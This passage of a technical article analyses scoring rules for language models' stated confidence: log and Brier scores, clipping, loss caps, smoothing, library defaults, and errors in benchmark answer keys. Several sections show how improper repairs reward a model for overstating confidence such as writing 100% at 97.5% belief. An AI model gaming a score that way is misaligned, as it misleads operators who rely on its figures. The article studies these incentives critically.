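| Log score (α = β = 0) | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 | infinite |
| Intermediate (α = β = ½) | 1/√(c(1 − c)) | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Brier score (α = β = 1) | constant | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

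The four rules give nearly the same penalties up to 90% confidence, then diverge. The log score isn't the harshest of them. The intermediate rule puts more and more weight on extreme thresholds, but its penalty for a wrong 100% is still finite. The penalty is infinite only when the total weight near c = 1 is infinite. The weights also needn't be symmetric. For language-model agents, Raghu and colleagues report the log score, which they call the "canonical unbounded default", together with the Brier score and the member with α = 2 and β = 4. The last of these puts most weight on thresholds around 25% and penalizes 0% confidence in a right answer twice as heavily as 100% confidence in a wrong one.

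The case for an infinite penalty depends on who will use the figures. If no operator has a threshold above 99.9%, a wrong 100% does no more harm than a wrong answer stated just above 99.9%, and even with the log score's weights the penalty stops at 6.91 nats. An infinite penalty assumes that for some operators a wrong acceptance is a million times as bad as a needless check, for others a billion times as bad, and so on. The developer of a public benchmark doesn't know who will rely on the results, and might choose the log score to avoid favouring any range of these ratios. Buja and colleagues, who write about fitting statistical models, think the log score may go too far. They would rather concentrate the weight around the thresholds that matter in the application, and they warn that trying to do well at both extremes can produce poor classification at both. When one model is better at ordinary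 thresholds and another at extreme ones, the choice of weights can also decide which model scores better.

### Objections and replies

In a 1998 paper that derived the Brier score from a set of axioms, the economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score is hypersensitive to tiny differences between probabilities near zero. If an event has a true probability of 0.1%, a forecaster who says 0% is off by a tenth of a percentage point but has an infinite expected loss. Selten also held that the penalty for mistaking one probability for another should be the same in both directions. The log score violates this, because stating 1% when the truth is 0% adds 0.01 nats to the expected loss, while stating 0% when the truth is 1% makes it infinite. Under the Brier score, either mistake adds 0.0001. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by Savage that for yes/no events only the squared distance has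 this symmetry, so anyone who accepts Selten's demand must use the Brier score.

But the log score is much less sensitive in expectation than alleged, provided the forecaster avoids an exact zero. For the event with a true probability of 0.1%, stating 0.01% adds 0.0014 nats to the average penalty compared with stating the true probability, and stating one in a billion adds 0.013. The penalty for one in a billion is 20.7 nats if the event happens, but it rarely does. The demand for symmetry is also disputable. Someone who overrates a remote danger at 1% takes some unnecessary precautions, while someone who puts a real danger at 0% takes no precautions, however inexpensive. Mathematics can't settle whether the two mistakes should be penalized equally, because that depends on a judgement about their consequences.

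The statistician Dennis Lindley defended a general ban on such zeros, which he called Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The rule forbids assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that could be otherwise. It rests on Bayes' theorem, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence. A forecaster who starts at zero therefore stays there whatever the evidence. Evidence can't raise a prior between 0 and 1 to certainty either. If each new piece of evidence is ten times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, three pieces raise 50% to 99.9% and six raise it to 99.9999%, but no finite number reaches 100%.

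Cromwell's rule applies to a model's stated confidence even in mathematics. Lindley made an exception for logical truths, but a model can't treat the correctness of its own answer as one, because it may have made a slip that it can't see. A model limited to whole percentages can follow the rule by writing 99 wherever it would have written 100, which adds only 0.01 nats to its penalty for each right answer. The rule doesn't settle how an evaluator should score a model that breaks it. The Brier score also discourages a dishonest 100%, but with a finite penalty.

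It is harder to defend giving one certain error the same infinite penalty as fifty. A defender of the log score can answer that both forecasters are refuted, or bankrupt, and that the degree doesn't matter, but this doesn't help an evaluator who has to choose between the two models. A better reply is to compare models first by their number of certain errors, then by their log loss on the remaining items. This keeps the incentive to be honest, because a model with any doubt lowers its expected number of certain errors by avoiding 0% and 100%, and minimizes its expected log loss on the remaining items by stating its true belief.

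Counting the errors made at 100% confidence makes it possible to rank the models that make them, but all of those models still rank below every model that makes none. Suppose two models each answer 999 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first states 99% for its right answers and 100% for its wrong one, while the second states 50% every time. The first model's figures are far more useful for almost any decision, and its Brier score is 0.001, compared with 0.25 for the second. Yet the second model has the better log score, 0.69 nats against infinity. That ranking makes sense only for an operator who considers one wrongly accepted answer worse than hundreds of needless checks.

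All three defences also assume that 100% means a probability of one, but a language model's "100" may mean something weaker, such as "very sure" or a figure rounded up. Kelly's gambler knows that he is staking everything, whereas a model asked only for a number from 0 to 100 hasn't been told that. One reply is that the score should judge the figure as its users will read it. Software that accepts answers above 99.9% will accept a "100" in either sense, and a wrong one will do the same harm. This reply works when the prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, as ConfidenceBench's does, or when software acts on the number. It fails when the evaluator creates the 100% by converting words such as "very high", because the claim of certainty then comes from the evaluator.

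## What do clipping, capping and smoothing do to the score and to honest reporting?

Clipping, capping and smoothing each keep the average log score finite. Clipping raises any stated probability below ε to ε and lowers any above 1 − ε to 1 − ε before taking the logarithm. Capping leaves the probabilities unchanged and limits the penalty for errors. Smoothing moves every probability slightly towards 50%. For the same ε, all three can give a wrong 100% the same penalty of ln(1/ε) nats, so they are easy to confuse, but they reward different reports.

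If a model gets 980 of 1,000 questions right and has no information about which 20 are wrong, its honest confidence is 98% on every question. The table shows its mean log loss if it states 98%, 99% or 100% throughout, with ε = 0.01 and the cap at ln 100 = 4.61 nats.

| Score | States 98% | States 99% | States 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified log score | 0.0980 | 0.1020 | infinite |
| Clipping | 0.0980 | 0.1020 | 0.1020 |
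| Loss cap | 0.0980 | 0.1020 | 0.0921 |
| Smoothing | 0.0998 | 0.0980 | 0.1020 |

Under clipping, an honest report of 98% still has the lowest loss. Under the loss cap, a report of 100% does, and under smoothing, a report of 99% does. The differences are small, but a longer test wouldn't remove them because they come from the rules, not from chance.

### Clipping keeps honesty optimal, with ties

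Write c(p) for the clipped figure:

c(p) = min(max(p, ε), 1 − ε).

The log loss is then −ln c(p) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c(p)) for a wrong one. At a stated 100%, a wrong answer has a loss of ln(1/ε), and a right answer has a loss of −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε. For a model that can state only whole percentages, the last column of the table shows how high its probability of being right must be before stating 100% has a lower expected loss than stating 99%.

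| ε | Wrong 100% (nats) | Right 100% (nats) | Reports that score the same as 100% | 100% beats 99% from a belief of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.051 | 95% and above | never (they tie) |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.010 | 99% and above | never (they tie) |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 99.9% and above | 99.61% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.82 | 0.000001 | 99.9999% and above | 99.89% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.54 | 10⁻¹⁵ | within 10⁻¹⁵ of certainty | 99.97% |

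The clipped score is proper but not strictly proper. Without clipping, the expected loss for a belief q falls as the report rises towards q and grows beyond it. If q is strictly between ε and 1 − ε, clipping leaves the honest report unchanged, and every other report still does worse. If q is 1 − ε or higher, the expected loss falls until the report reaches 1 − ε and is flat from there to 100%. The honest report is in that flat range, so no other report beats it, but every report in the range ties with it. Likewise, if q is ε or lower, all reports from 0% to ε tie.

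Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves a closely related lemma that restricts the forecasts themselves to the range from ε to 1 − ε. Under this restriction, the loss never exceeds ln(1/ε), and the best forecast is q if q lies in the range and otherwise the nearer end of the range. This version has no ties, because a forecaster limited to 99% can't state 100%. Li needs the bound because standard results on how closely a sample average follows the true expectation apply readily to losses with a finite maximum, and the unmodified log score has none.

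Clipping also has a meaning in terms of the operators and thresholds described earlier. If the evaluator sets the log score's weight on a threshold c, 1/(c(1 − c)), to zero below ε and above 1 − ε, a wrong answer stated at a figure p inside the range costs

∫ 1/(1 − c) dc from ε to p = −ln(1 − p) + ln(1 − ε),

and a right one costs −ln p + ln(1 − ε). Both differ from the ordinary log loss by the same constant, which no report can change. Clipping at ε = 0.001 therefore gives the same incentives as a log score that ignores every operator with a threshold above 99.9%, for whom a wrong acceptance is more than 999 times as bad as a needless check. It also ignores thresholds below 0.1%. The ties follow from this, since no remaining operator would treat 99.95% and 100% differently.

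#### Coarse scales under clipping

On whole percentages with ε = 0.001, the clipped score treats 100% as 99.9%. Compared with 99%, this saves ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905 nats when the answer is right and costs an extra ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 nats when it is wrong. Writing 100 is the better choice when

0.00905 q > 2.303 (1 − q),

which holds from q = 99.61%. Ordinary rounding would turn any belief above 99.5% into 100, so a model that rounds honestly loses a little on beliefs between 99.5% and 99.61%.

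The gap is wider on a coarser scale. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also clip at ε = 0.001 but ask for a whole number from 0 to 10. They acknowledge that clipping rewards all reports within ε of an end equally, and argue that this hardly matters when ε is small. On their scale it doesn't matter at all, because 10 is the only report in the top range and 0 the only one in the bottom range. The choice between 9 and 10 matters more. Reporting 10 instead of 9 improves the score by 0.104 nats if the answer is right and worsens it by 4.605 nats if it is wrong, so 10 is the better report once the model's belief reaches 97.8%. Clipping therefore makes 10 a reasonable report without complete certainty, and a model that always chooses the report with the best expected score could be wrong on up to 2.2% of the answers it rates 10.

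### A loss cap makes 100% a bargain

With a cap of L nats, the penalty is

min(−ln p, L) for a right answer, and min(−ln(1 − p), L) for a wrong one.

Let t be the probability that the model gave to what turned out true. Clipping computes the penalty as −ln min(max(t, ε), 1 − ε). In code, leaving out the outer minimum can be the only difference between clipping and a loss cap, which computes −ln max(t, ε). Under the cap, the largest penalty is L = ln(1/ε), and a correct answer given 100% confidence receives a penalty of exactly zero.

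That missing operation alone makes the score improper. With ε = 0.01, a model that raises its report from 99% to 100% still receives a penalty of 4.61 nats if it is wrong, but its penalty falls by 0.01 nats if it is right. Under clipping, the penalty would be the same for both reports. On whole percentages, 100% is therefore always at least as good as 99% under this cap, and better whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

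To find how far the distortion reaches, compare the two candidates for the best report. Up to 1 − ε, the cap changes nothing for a confident model, so the honest report q is the best one in that range and its expected loss is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

When the reported confidence is above 1 − ε, the penalty for an error stays at L, while the penalty for a right answer keeps falling as the confidence rises. The best report in this range is therefore 100%, with an expected loss of (1 − q)L. The table compares this report with the honest one for L = 4.61, where the cap begins at exactly 99%.

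| Belief q | Expected loss of the honest report | Expected loss of 100% | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.461 | honest |
| 95% | 0.199 | 0.230 | honest |
| 97% | 0.135 | 0.138 | honest |
| 98% | 0.098 | 0.092 | 100% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.046 | 100% |

The two losses are equal at a belief of about 97.3%. A model that minimized its capped loss would state 100% for any belief above that, 0% for any belief below about 2.7%, and its actual belief in between. It would therefore never state 98% or 99%.

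An approximation gives the jump for other caps. When the chance of an error, x = 1 − q, is small, the honest report has an expected loss of about x(1 + ln(1/x)), while 100% has an expected loss of xL. The two are equal when ln(1/x) = L − 1, so x is about 2.72 times ε. A cap of 6.91 nats (ε = 0.001) moves the jump to 99.73%. For a cap of 3.00 nats (ε = 0.05), the approximation is rough, and the exact calculation puts the jump at 87.3%. A model that did well under that cap could state 100% for answers with a one-in-eight chance of being wrong.

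When the cap is 4.61, each exaggeration lowers the model's expected penalty by at most about 0.01 nats, but someone who relies on the stated confidence can lose more. Suppose an operator's software accepts answers stated with at least 99% confidence and sends the rest to be checked. This threshold corresponds to a loss of 0.99 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.01 for checking a correct one, on a scale where the two add up to 1. If the model's confidence is 97.5% but it states 100%, the software accepts the answer, with an expected loss of 0.025 × 0.99 = 0.0248. Checking it would have an expected loss of 0.975 × 0.01 = 0.0098. The exaggeration therefore lowers the model's expected penalty by about 0.002 nats and raises the operator's expected loss by a factor of 2.5.

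### Smoothing rewards slight exaggeration everywhere

Smoothing replaces the stated figure p by

p′ = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

and computes the ordinary log loss of p′. With ε = 0.05, it turns 100% into 95%, 90% into 86% and 0% into 5%, and leaves 50% where it is. The largest penalty is again ln(1/ε), and a right 100% costs −ln(1 − ε), exactly as under clipping. The two repairs differ for the figures in between, which clipping leaves alone.

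Because the log score is proper, the expected loss is lowest when the smoothed figure equals the belief, p′ = q. Solving for p gives the best report:

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

When ε = 0.05, a model with a belief of 90% should therefore report 0.85/0.9 = 94.4%, which smoothing brings back to 90%. If it reports 90%, the evaluator scores 86%, and the expected loss is 0.007 nats higher. For beliefs of 95% or more, the formula gives 100% or more, so the best report is 100%. Likewise, the best report for a belief of 5% or less is 0%. When ε = 0.001, the best report for a belief of 90% is 90.08%, which rounds to 90% if reports are whole percentages.

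This distortion affects every belief except one of exactly 50%, but honest reports become optimal again if ε equals the rate at which the answer key records the wrong outcome.

Programmers also avoid the logarithm of zero by adding ε inside it. The penalty is then −ln(p + ε) for a right answer and −ln(1 − p + ε) for a wrong one. The expected loss is

−q ln(p + ε) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p + ε),

and its derivative with respect to p is zero when

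q(1 − p + ε) = (1 − q)(p + ε).

The terms in pq cancel, which leaves

p = q(1 + 2ε) − ε.

With ε = 0.05 added to each probability inside the logarithm, the best report for a belief of 90% is 94%, close to the 94.4% under smoothing. The two arguments of the logarithm, p + ε and 1 − p + ε, add up to 1 + 2ε, and dividing both by that sum gives ordinary smoothing with the slightly smaller constant ε/(1 + 2ε). The division raises every penalty by ln(1 + 2ε), so it does not affect the incentives. Without the division, a correct report of 100% receives a negative penalty, −ln(1 + ε), so a perfect record has a mean log loss below zero.

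The next table shows the best report for several beliefs when ε = 0.05 and the loss cap is 3.00 nats. Few evaluators would choose an ε this large, but it makes the differences easy to see.

| Belief | Clipping | Loss cap | Smoothing | Adding ε inside the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 61.1% | 61% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 83.3% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 94.4% | 94% |
| 94% | 94% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
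| 96% | anything from 95% to 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The loss cap doesn't distort the report when the model's belief is 80%, but it distorts it greatly at 90%. Smoothing distorts both reports by a few percentage points. An operator who knew ε could reverse the smoothing formula to recover any belief between 5% and 95%, but couldn't do the same under the cap, because every belief above 87.3% leads to the same report of 100%.

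### What common software does by default

Standard libraries usually apply one of these repairs to stated confidences automatically. The *log_loss* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, clips on both sides. It sets ε to the machine precision of the number format, which is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can hold. For 64-bit numbers, the usual format in Python, ε is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the penalty for a wrong answer given 100% confidence is 36.0 nats. For 32-bit numbers, ε is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the penalty is 15.9 nats.

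In version 1.1, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* let the user set ε. The default was 10⁻¹⁵, which gives a wrong answer stated at 100% confidence a penalty of 34.5 nats. A later change to the scikit-learn code removed the option to set ε, so an evaluator who wants ε = 0.001 now has to clip the probabilities before calling the function. In R, mlr-org's *classif logloss* (2024) still lets the user set ε, which is 10⁻¹⁵ by default, and clips on both sides.

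Keras, a library for building neural networks, also clips probabilities. Its default ε is 10⁻⁷, according to TensorFlow's *tf.keras.backend.set_epsilon*. That function changes ε for the whole program, so a setting made for another purpose can alter the score. Keras computes the loss in 32-bit numbers by default, according to *loss binary crossentropy*, a documentation page for its R interface. In that format 1 − 10⁻⁷ rounds to about 1 − 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, so the penalty is 15.94 nats for stating 100% on a false claim and 16.12 for stating 0% on a true one, although the formula treats the two errors alike.

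Code can also combine repairs. In *Model.evaluate() not returning expected loss in certain contexts*, a thread on a Google developer forum, a user tries to reproduce a Keras loss with code that clips at 10⁻⁷ and then adds another 10⁻⁷ inside the logarithm. The penalty for a right answer stated at 0% is then −ln(2 × 10⁻⁷) = 15.4 nats.

PyTorch's *BCELoss*, a loss function for training neural networks, caps the loss by limiting logarithms to a minimum of −100. The loss is therefore 100 nats for a wrong prediction made with 100% confidence and zero for a right one. The documentation explains the cap as a way to avoid problems in training. An infinite logarithm can be multiplied by zero, which has no defined value, and an infinite loss would put an infinite term in the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust the network.

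| Software | Repair | ε or cap | Wrong 100% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, 64-bit numbers | clipping | ε = 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.0 |
| scikit-learn, 32-bit numbers | clipping | ε = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.9 |
| scikit-learn 1.1 | clipping | ε = 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 |
| mlr-org, in R | clipping | ε = 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 |
| Keras, 32-bit numbers | clipping | ε = 10⁻⁷ | 15.9 |
| PyTorch | loss cap | L = 100 | 100 |

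PyTorch's cap is so high that its flaw has almost no practical effect on a continuous scale, where a model gains by rounding up to 100% only if its belief is within about 10⁻⁴³ of certainty. On whole percentages, 100% has a better expected score than 99% only when the belief is above about 99.99%. The size of the penalty is a bigger concern. If the answer is wrong, the largest 32-bit number below 1 receives a penalty of 16.6 nats, while exactly 1 receives 100. The penalty for a wrong 100% ranges from 15.9 to 100 nats across these libraries, so a published mean log loss that includes such errors is hard to interpret unless the software and number format are also reported.

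These defaults work well for their original purpose of stopping a calculation from failing when a classifier's probability rounds to 0 or 1. But their values are based on how computers store fractions, which is unrelated to a model's actual confidence when it outputs 100%.

### Repairs the model can and can't respond to

Clipping can't influence what a model writes if the evaluator does it afterwards without telling the model. Most uses of ε are like this. Li, for instance, combines many automated judges' verdicts on two responses to the same prompt into a probability that one response is better, then clips the probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 "for numerical stability".

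Even so, clipping affects the reported score. On RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 such comparisons, Li reports a mean log loss of 0.006 nats for the full panel of judges. With ε = 0.001, every comparison adds at least 0.001 nats, so about a sixth of that mean was unavoidable. The maximum penalty rarely applied. Each test used half of the comparisons, so the total loss was about 5.6 nats, less than the 6.91 nats from a single error at the limit. With ε = 0.01, the unavoidable loss alone would have been 0.010 nats per comparison, more than the reported mean.

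In other data the maximum penalty matters a great deal. Raghu and colleagues tested the stated confidence of an agent on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. At each step the agent gave a probability that it would eventually succeed, and most of these probabilities were near 90%, 95% or 100%. Over 201 runs, the average log score was 5.66 nats worse than the base-rate reference. The penalty for a failure at 99% confidence is only 4.61 nats, so an average this bad must include failures at 100% or extremely close to it, where ε determines the penalty. With ε = 0.01, no penalty could exceed 4.61 nats, and a gap of 5.66 would be impossible.

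Recalibration adjusts the figures with a curve fitted to other outcomes, and in this case it moved the score to 0.008 nats better than the reference. A common form of it, which Li also uses, still requires the evaluator to choose an ε before fitting the curve, because it starts from the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which are infinite at 100%. A stated 100% has log-odds of 6.9 if ε is 0.001 and 34.5 if ε is 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 2.9 for a stated 95%. The choice can therefore change the fitted curve, and with it the adjusted figures for every other answer.

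An improper repair can do harm even if the model never receives the score as feedback. In the example with 980 right answers out of 1,000, the capped score ranks a model that always writes 100% above an honest model with the same knowledge. A developer who uses that score to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the version that exaggerates, and over many rounds this selection has an effect similar to training. Clipping avoids this bias because the honest model's expected score is never worse than the exaggerating model's, though it may be no better when the honest model's confidence is above 1 − ε.

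A model can respond directly to a scoring rule when the prompt explains it or when training rewards the score. The prompt used by Bani-Harouni and colleagues asks for a confidence but doesn't mention the reward, so clipping can affect the model only through the rewards it receives. The exact formula therefore matters, and the one printed in their appendix doesn't match their description. They write that they clip the confidence to between ε and 1 − ε. But the printed reward for a wrong answer is the logarithm of min(1 − p, 1 − ε), which is still the logarithm of zero when p is 100%, so anyone who copied it would get the infinite penalty back. The correct expression is max(1 − p, ε). The training code probably clipped the confidence as the text describes, because they also rescale the rewards to lie between −1 and 1, which is impossible if one of them is infinite.

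An evaluator can also tell the model about the limit by building it into the scale, for example by asking for a whole number from 1 to 99. The largest penalty is then 4.61 nats, the code needs no ε, and a model that is more than 99% sure has one best report, 99. A model limited to this scale is the restricted forecaster of Li's lemma. The scoring rule is unchanged, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. The model can't express a difference between 99% and 99.99%, but clipping at ε = 0.01 would ignore that difference too.

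## What happens when the answer key is wrong?

The log score depends on the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. The reference answer may be incorrect, the grading software may fail to recognize a right answer, or whoever settles a forecasting question may record the wrong result. A model that states 0% or 100% confidence can therefore receive the maximum penalty even when it is right.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and the key is wrong on 20 of them, so the key's error rate η is 2%. The table compares three models, with clipping at ε = 10⁻⁶.

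| Model | Mean log loss | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer, states 100% | 0.28 | 0.0200 |
| Knows every answer, states 98% | 0.10 | 0.0196 |
| Right 95% of the time, states 95% | 0.25 | 0.064 |

The first model's penalty is 13.8 nats for each of the 20 wrong entries in the key and almost zero for the rest, so its mean penalty is 0.02 × 13.8 = 0.28 nats. The second model's penalty is 3.91 nats for each wrong entry and 0.020 for each of the others. These two models have nearly the same Brier score, and the third model's is much worse. The first model has the worst log score of the three, although it made no mistakes.

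A smaller ε makes this worse. With scikit-learn's default for 64-bit numbers, the 20 wrong entries raise the first model's mean log loss to 0.72 nats. A model that stated 50% every time would score 0.69.

As a model improves, a larger share of its recorded errors at 100% confidence come from mistakes in the key. Suppose a model states 100% on 10,000 such questions and gets 100 of them wrong, and the key is again wrong 2% of the time. On average, the key marks 198 of the model's 9,900 right answers as wrong and 2 of its 100 wrong answers as right. About two thirds of the 296 recorded errors then come from the key.

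### The best report predicts the key

Let q again be the probability that the answer is right, and suppose the record reverses the true outcome with probability η, regardless of the question and of which outcome is true. The record then shows a right answer with probability

a = q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η = η + (1 − 2η)q.

The log score and the Brier score are both proper, so under either one a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting p = a, the probability that the grader will mark its answer right. The two rules differ in how much they penalize a model that states its true belief q instead, as the next table shows for η = 2%.

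| Belief q | Best report a | Extra log loss for stating q | Extra Brier score for stating q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 88.4% | 0.0014 | 0.00026 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 0.013 | 0.00038 |
| 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.044 | 0.00040 |
| 100% | 98% | infinite | 0.00040 |

The extra Brier score is (q − a)² = η²(1 − 2q)², which never exceeds η². The extra log loss has no upper limit, and even when probabilities are clipped at 10⁻⁶, it is 0.18 nats for a belief of 100%.

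Smoothing with ε = η fixes the incentive because it turns an honest report of q into η + (1 − 2η)q, which equals a. The distortion from smoothing cancels the distortion from key errors. A model that is certain of its answer can state 100% again. If η = 0.02, its penalty when the key is wrong is ln(1/0.02) = 3.91 nats.

In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) prove a more general version for training classifiers on mislabelled data. They multiply the predicted probabilities by a matrix of the chances that each true class is recorded as each possible label, then apply a proper loss. The best prediction is then the same under faulty labels as under clean ones. Their theorem covers the squared loss as well as the log loss, so an evaluator can smooth the Brier score in the same way.

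The matrix also handles asymmetric errors, which matter for multiple-choice tests. When the key is wrong, a right answer is always recorded as an error, but a wrong answer is recorded as a success only if it matches the key. With four options and random wrong picks, a wrong answer matches a wrong key a third of the time. A guesser's recorded success rate then stays at 25%, whereas the symmetric formula gives 26%. The difference is small at high confidence, where a belief of 90% leads to a best report of 88.3% instead of 88.4%.

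Smoothing can't recover the information lost to errors in the answer key. With a 2% error rate, even a model that answers every question correctly with 100% confidence has a mean smoothed log loss of 0.098 nats. *Label Noise* (2023) derives such lower bounds, including for error rates that vary from item to item. Smoothing also requires the evaluator to know the error rate η. If the true rate is 2% and the evaluator smooths with ε = 0.05, a model gets its best expected score by stating 100% whenever its actual confidence is above about 97%.

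### Clamping in a toy model

A forecaster that suspects errors in the answer key can also protect itself by clipping its probabilities to between t and 1 − t before reporting them. The evaluator then applies the ordinary log score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this clipping "clamping" in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

An obvious objection is that clamping matters only if a test has many questions with probabilities near 0% or 100%. To answer it, Paleka and colleagues assume a set of questions whose true probabilities are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, so that few are extreme. The record reverses each outcome with probability η. A forecaster who knows and states every true probability has an expected log loss of

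1/2 + η,

where the 1/2 comes from the events' own uncertainty. A forecaster who clamps at t has an expected log loss of

1/2 + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t).

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best threshold,

t* = 2η/(1 + 2η),

and substituting it back shows that clamping lowers the expected loss by

2η − ln(1 + 2η),

which is positive for any η between 0 and 1/2.

A clamping forecaster states t for every question with a true probability between 0 and t. These probabilities average t/2, so the event is recorded as happening in a share η + (1 − 2η)t/2 of these questions. That share is the best single forecast for the group, and setting it equal to t gives the threshold t* again.

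For η = 0.02, t* is about 0.038 and the gain is about 0.0008 nats, on an expected loss of 0.52. Smoothing the reports would gain more, about 0.0014 nats, because it also corrects the probabilities in the middle. Both gains are tiny because extreme forecasts are rare in this model. Only 2% of the questions have a true probability below 1% or above 99%, and only 0.02% have one within 0.01 percentage points of 0% or 100%. As forecasts approach certainty, they become rare faster than the penalty grows. The unclamped forecaster loses an average of 1.5 nats on a reversed outcome, compared with 0.5 on a correct one.

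A model that writes 100% on a fixed share of its answers loses this protection. Each such answer has a probability η of an infinite penalty, so the model's expected loss is infinite, and so is the gain from clamping. If the evaluator clips, the gain is finite but depends on ε. For the model that knows every answer and states 100%, moving to 98% gains 0.18 nats at ε = 10⁻⁶, which is over 200 times the gain in the toy model, and 0.59 nats at ε = 10⁻¹⁵.

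Paleka and colleagues conclude that the log score doesn't reward stating the true probability when the answer key contains errors, though they still recommend reporting it alongside other measures. They don't propose a corrected rule because that would require modeling how the errors are distributed, which depends on how the dataset was collected.

### How often is the record wrong?

Published error rates for the outcomes of event forecasts are mostly a few percent. Paleka and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found that 1% to 5% of outcomes were wrong when a system based on the search engine Perplexity settled the questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents settle 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, then paid an expert to settle a random 100 by hand. The expert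 found four errors, from which the researchers estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

Only two of the four were reversed outcomes, one in each direction. The system should have annulled the other two questions because the specified data source was unavailable, so neither had a correct outcome. Two reversals in 100 are consistent with an η from about 0.2% to 7%, which gives only a rough guide for setting ε = η. People make such errors too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that human answers to UMA's oracle, a service that settles bets on real-world events, are 98.2% accurate, compared with 89.3% for GPT-4o, an older model.

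The rates for difficult question-answering benchmarks are much higher, but they usually combine several kinds of flaw. On 12 June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from badly stated problems, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of problems where Epoch found a wrong answer key. A month earlier, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

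In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) separate the causes further. The original graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to 250 of 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, and the researchers had physicists review those answers. The reviewers attributed only 12 rejections to mistakes by the model. In 95 cases the answer was right but the grader failed to recognize it. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

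In the remaining 143 cases, the question or the reference answer was at fault. One reference answer was −√2 for a ratio that can't be negative; the correct value was 2 − √2. Another question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data. A wrong reference answer reverses the outcome, as assumed for η. But a question with too little information has no right answer, so the probability that an answer is right has no clear meaning. Ansari and colleagues count both as benchmark errors, so their total doesn't give a value for η either.

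Two of the reviewers independently labeled the cause for 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review then settled. In 34 of those 56, they disagreed only about whether the cause was the benchmark or the grader. The finding that the model was rarely the cause is therefore more reliable than the split between benchmark and grader.

Grader errors alone affected 19% of the 502 questions, but the rate varied widely by benchmark. They affected 4 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, and 48 of 100 questions from PRISM-Physics, which uses a rule-based grader. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) finds a similar spread for questions about images. On one benchmark, ST-VQA, a language model judged 28% to 48% of the rejected answers acceptable, and accepting them would raise accuracy by 7.5 to 10.8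 percentage points. On a benchmark of questions about charts, it accepted at most 4%.

### Errors cluster on hard questions

All the formulas above assume the same η for every question. Patrini and colleagues let the rate vary by class but not by item, and they call even that an approximation. *From Small to Large*, a 2026 study of medical benchmarks, shows how rough this approximation can be. Twelve models answered 3,076 questions, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the answer keys for three groups of these questions. The table gives the results.

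| Questions | Number audited | Key wrong or outdated | Alternative answer or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models answered correctly | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 6 | 54 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 19 | 46 |

The share of wrong or outdated keys rises from zero to 1.3% and then to 18%. On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. That suggests a faulty key, but models trained on similar text can also share a mistake, and no clinician checked the flags. The zero in the first row is also weak evidence, because a language model acting as auditor may be unlikely to reject a key that twelve other models agree with.

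*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a related pattern to find bad labels, flagging items that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One model agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%, which may mean that the labels were in that model's training data. The log score gives no penalty to a model that states 100% confidence in a memorized wrong label, but gives the maximum penalty to one that states 100% confidence in the correct answer.

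Smoothing with an average η fails when errors cluster. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 questions are easy and have a perfect key, and that the key is wrong on 20 of the 200 hard ones. The average error rate is 2%, but smoothing with ε = 0.02 distorts the reports on both groups. On an easy question, a model with a belief of 98% does best by stating 100%. On a hard question, an answer with a 90% chance of being right is marked correct only 82% of the time, so the best report is 83%.

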